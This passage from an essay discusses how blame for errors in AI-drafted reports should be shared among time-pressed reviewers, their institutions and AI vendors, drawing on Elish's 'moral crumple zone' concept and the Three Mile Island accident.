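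Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe how institutions can overload reviewers. They say that writing a report used to take about 80% of the effort and reviewing it 20%, but AI has reversed these proportions, and reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". If the experts then resign, less experienced colleagues who trust AI more may take over and approve drafts faster. This account draws on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, and the percentages are not measurements. But it shows how quality could fall even if no reviewer becomes careless.

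Vendors control things that neither the signer nor the institution can change, such as whether each sentence in a summary links to its source. If a model tends to drop negatives, every customer's drafts will have that fault, and the vendor is best placed to find and fix it. The vendor's responsibility is greatest if it hid a known fault or promised accuracy it could not deliver, and smallest if the customer ignored its instructions.

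According to the European Commission, a company that markets an AI system for almost any purpose can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. But a public body can take on the provider's duties itself. An exam board might do so if it set up a general chatbot to mark essays, because that would change the system's purpose to a high-risk one. These duties concern compliance with the Act and don't by themselves determine who compensates a pupil for a wrong mark.

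A contractor who uses AI and delivers a finished report is closer to an author than to a software vendor, and can check the text before delivery. What the client can recover depends largely on whether the contract set a quality standard, as Deloitte's did and the State Bar of California's did not.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation in a similar way, and this can happen without anyone planning to make them a scapegoat.

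One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted.

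Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse. But blaming only them leaves out the managers and designers who created the conditions they worked in. Managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves, and the designers had left out the gauge.

A caseworker whose AI summary lacks page references is in a similar position, because she can't quickly see where the summary differs from the interview. Deleting the drafts makes her position worse, because others can then mistake the model's errors for hers.

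A serious reply to Elish's argument is that a reviewer who expects the council to blame every error on workload or software has less reason to open the transcript. When several people share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked. An institution also can't read a transcript itself, so it needs a person who feels obliged to do so.

This is a good reason to keep personal responsibility, but not to extend it to things the reviewer couldn't control. She can answer for how she used her time, whether she reported doubts, and whether she signed a statement she knew to be false. Her managers can answer for the time they gave her. Blaming them for an impossible deadline doesn't excuse her if she lied about reading the file, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them.

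### Fifteen minutes for a 50-page report

According to Tate and Yang, AI can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but a reviewer needs hours to make it ready for use. Suppose a manager gives the reviewer only 15 minutes. At 400 words a page and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, she would need about 83 minutes to read the whole report, so she can read only nine pages. If the errors are evenly spread and she spots every one on those pages, she will catch 18% of them and have no time left to open any sources.

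If an editor has read only nine pages of a report but signs a statement that she reviewed all of it and found it accurate, she is responsible for making a false statement. It is much harder to blame her for missing an error on page 37. She could refuse to sign or state how much she read, but how much we can expect this of her depends on whether she can do it safely. A senior official can send the report back, while a temporary worker may lose her job for doing so.

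She is also responsible for using the 15 minutes sensibly. At three minutes each, she could look up five references. In a list like the one in South Africa's draft AI policy, where at least six of the 67 sources were false, she would have a 38% chance of finding a false one. Finding one would give her a good reason to send the report back.

The institution is responsible for most of the errors the editor had no time to find, and it can't use her signature as evidence of a proper review. If the report decided an individual's case and her 15 minutes were the only human involvement, it is doubtful that they would count as "meaningful" involvement under UK law, although the law sets no minimum time. The vendor is responsible for faults in its model, but not for the deadline, unless it sold the tool by claiming that a report takes only minutes to check.

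If she had had three hours and spent only 15 minutes, most of the responsibility for the missed errors would move to her. If she had warned her manager in writing and he had told her to sign anyway, blaming "the institution" would understate his personal responsibility. Time pressure excuses missed errors more readily than added ones. Even if she had no time to check whether Mrs Lane wanted to move to a care home, she could have left the model's correct sentence alone.
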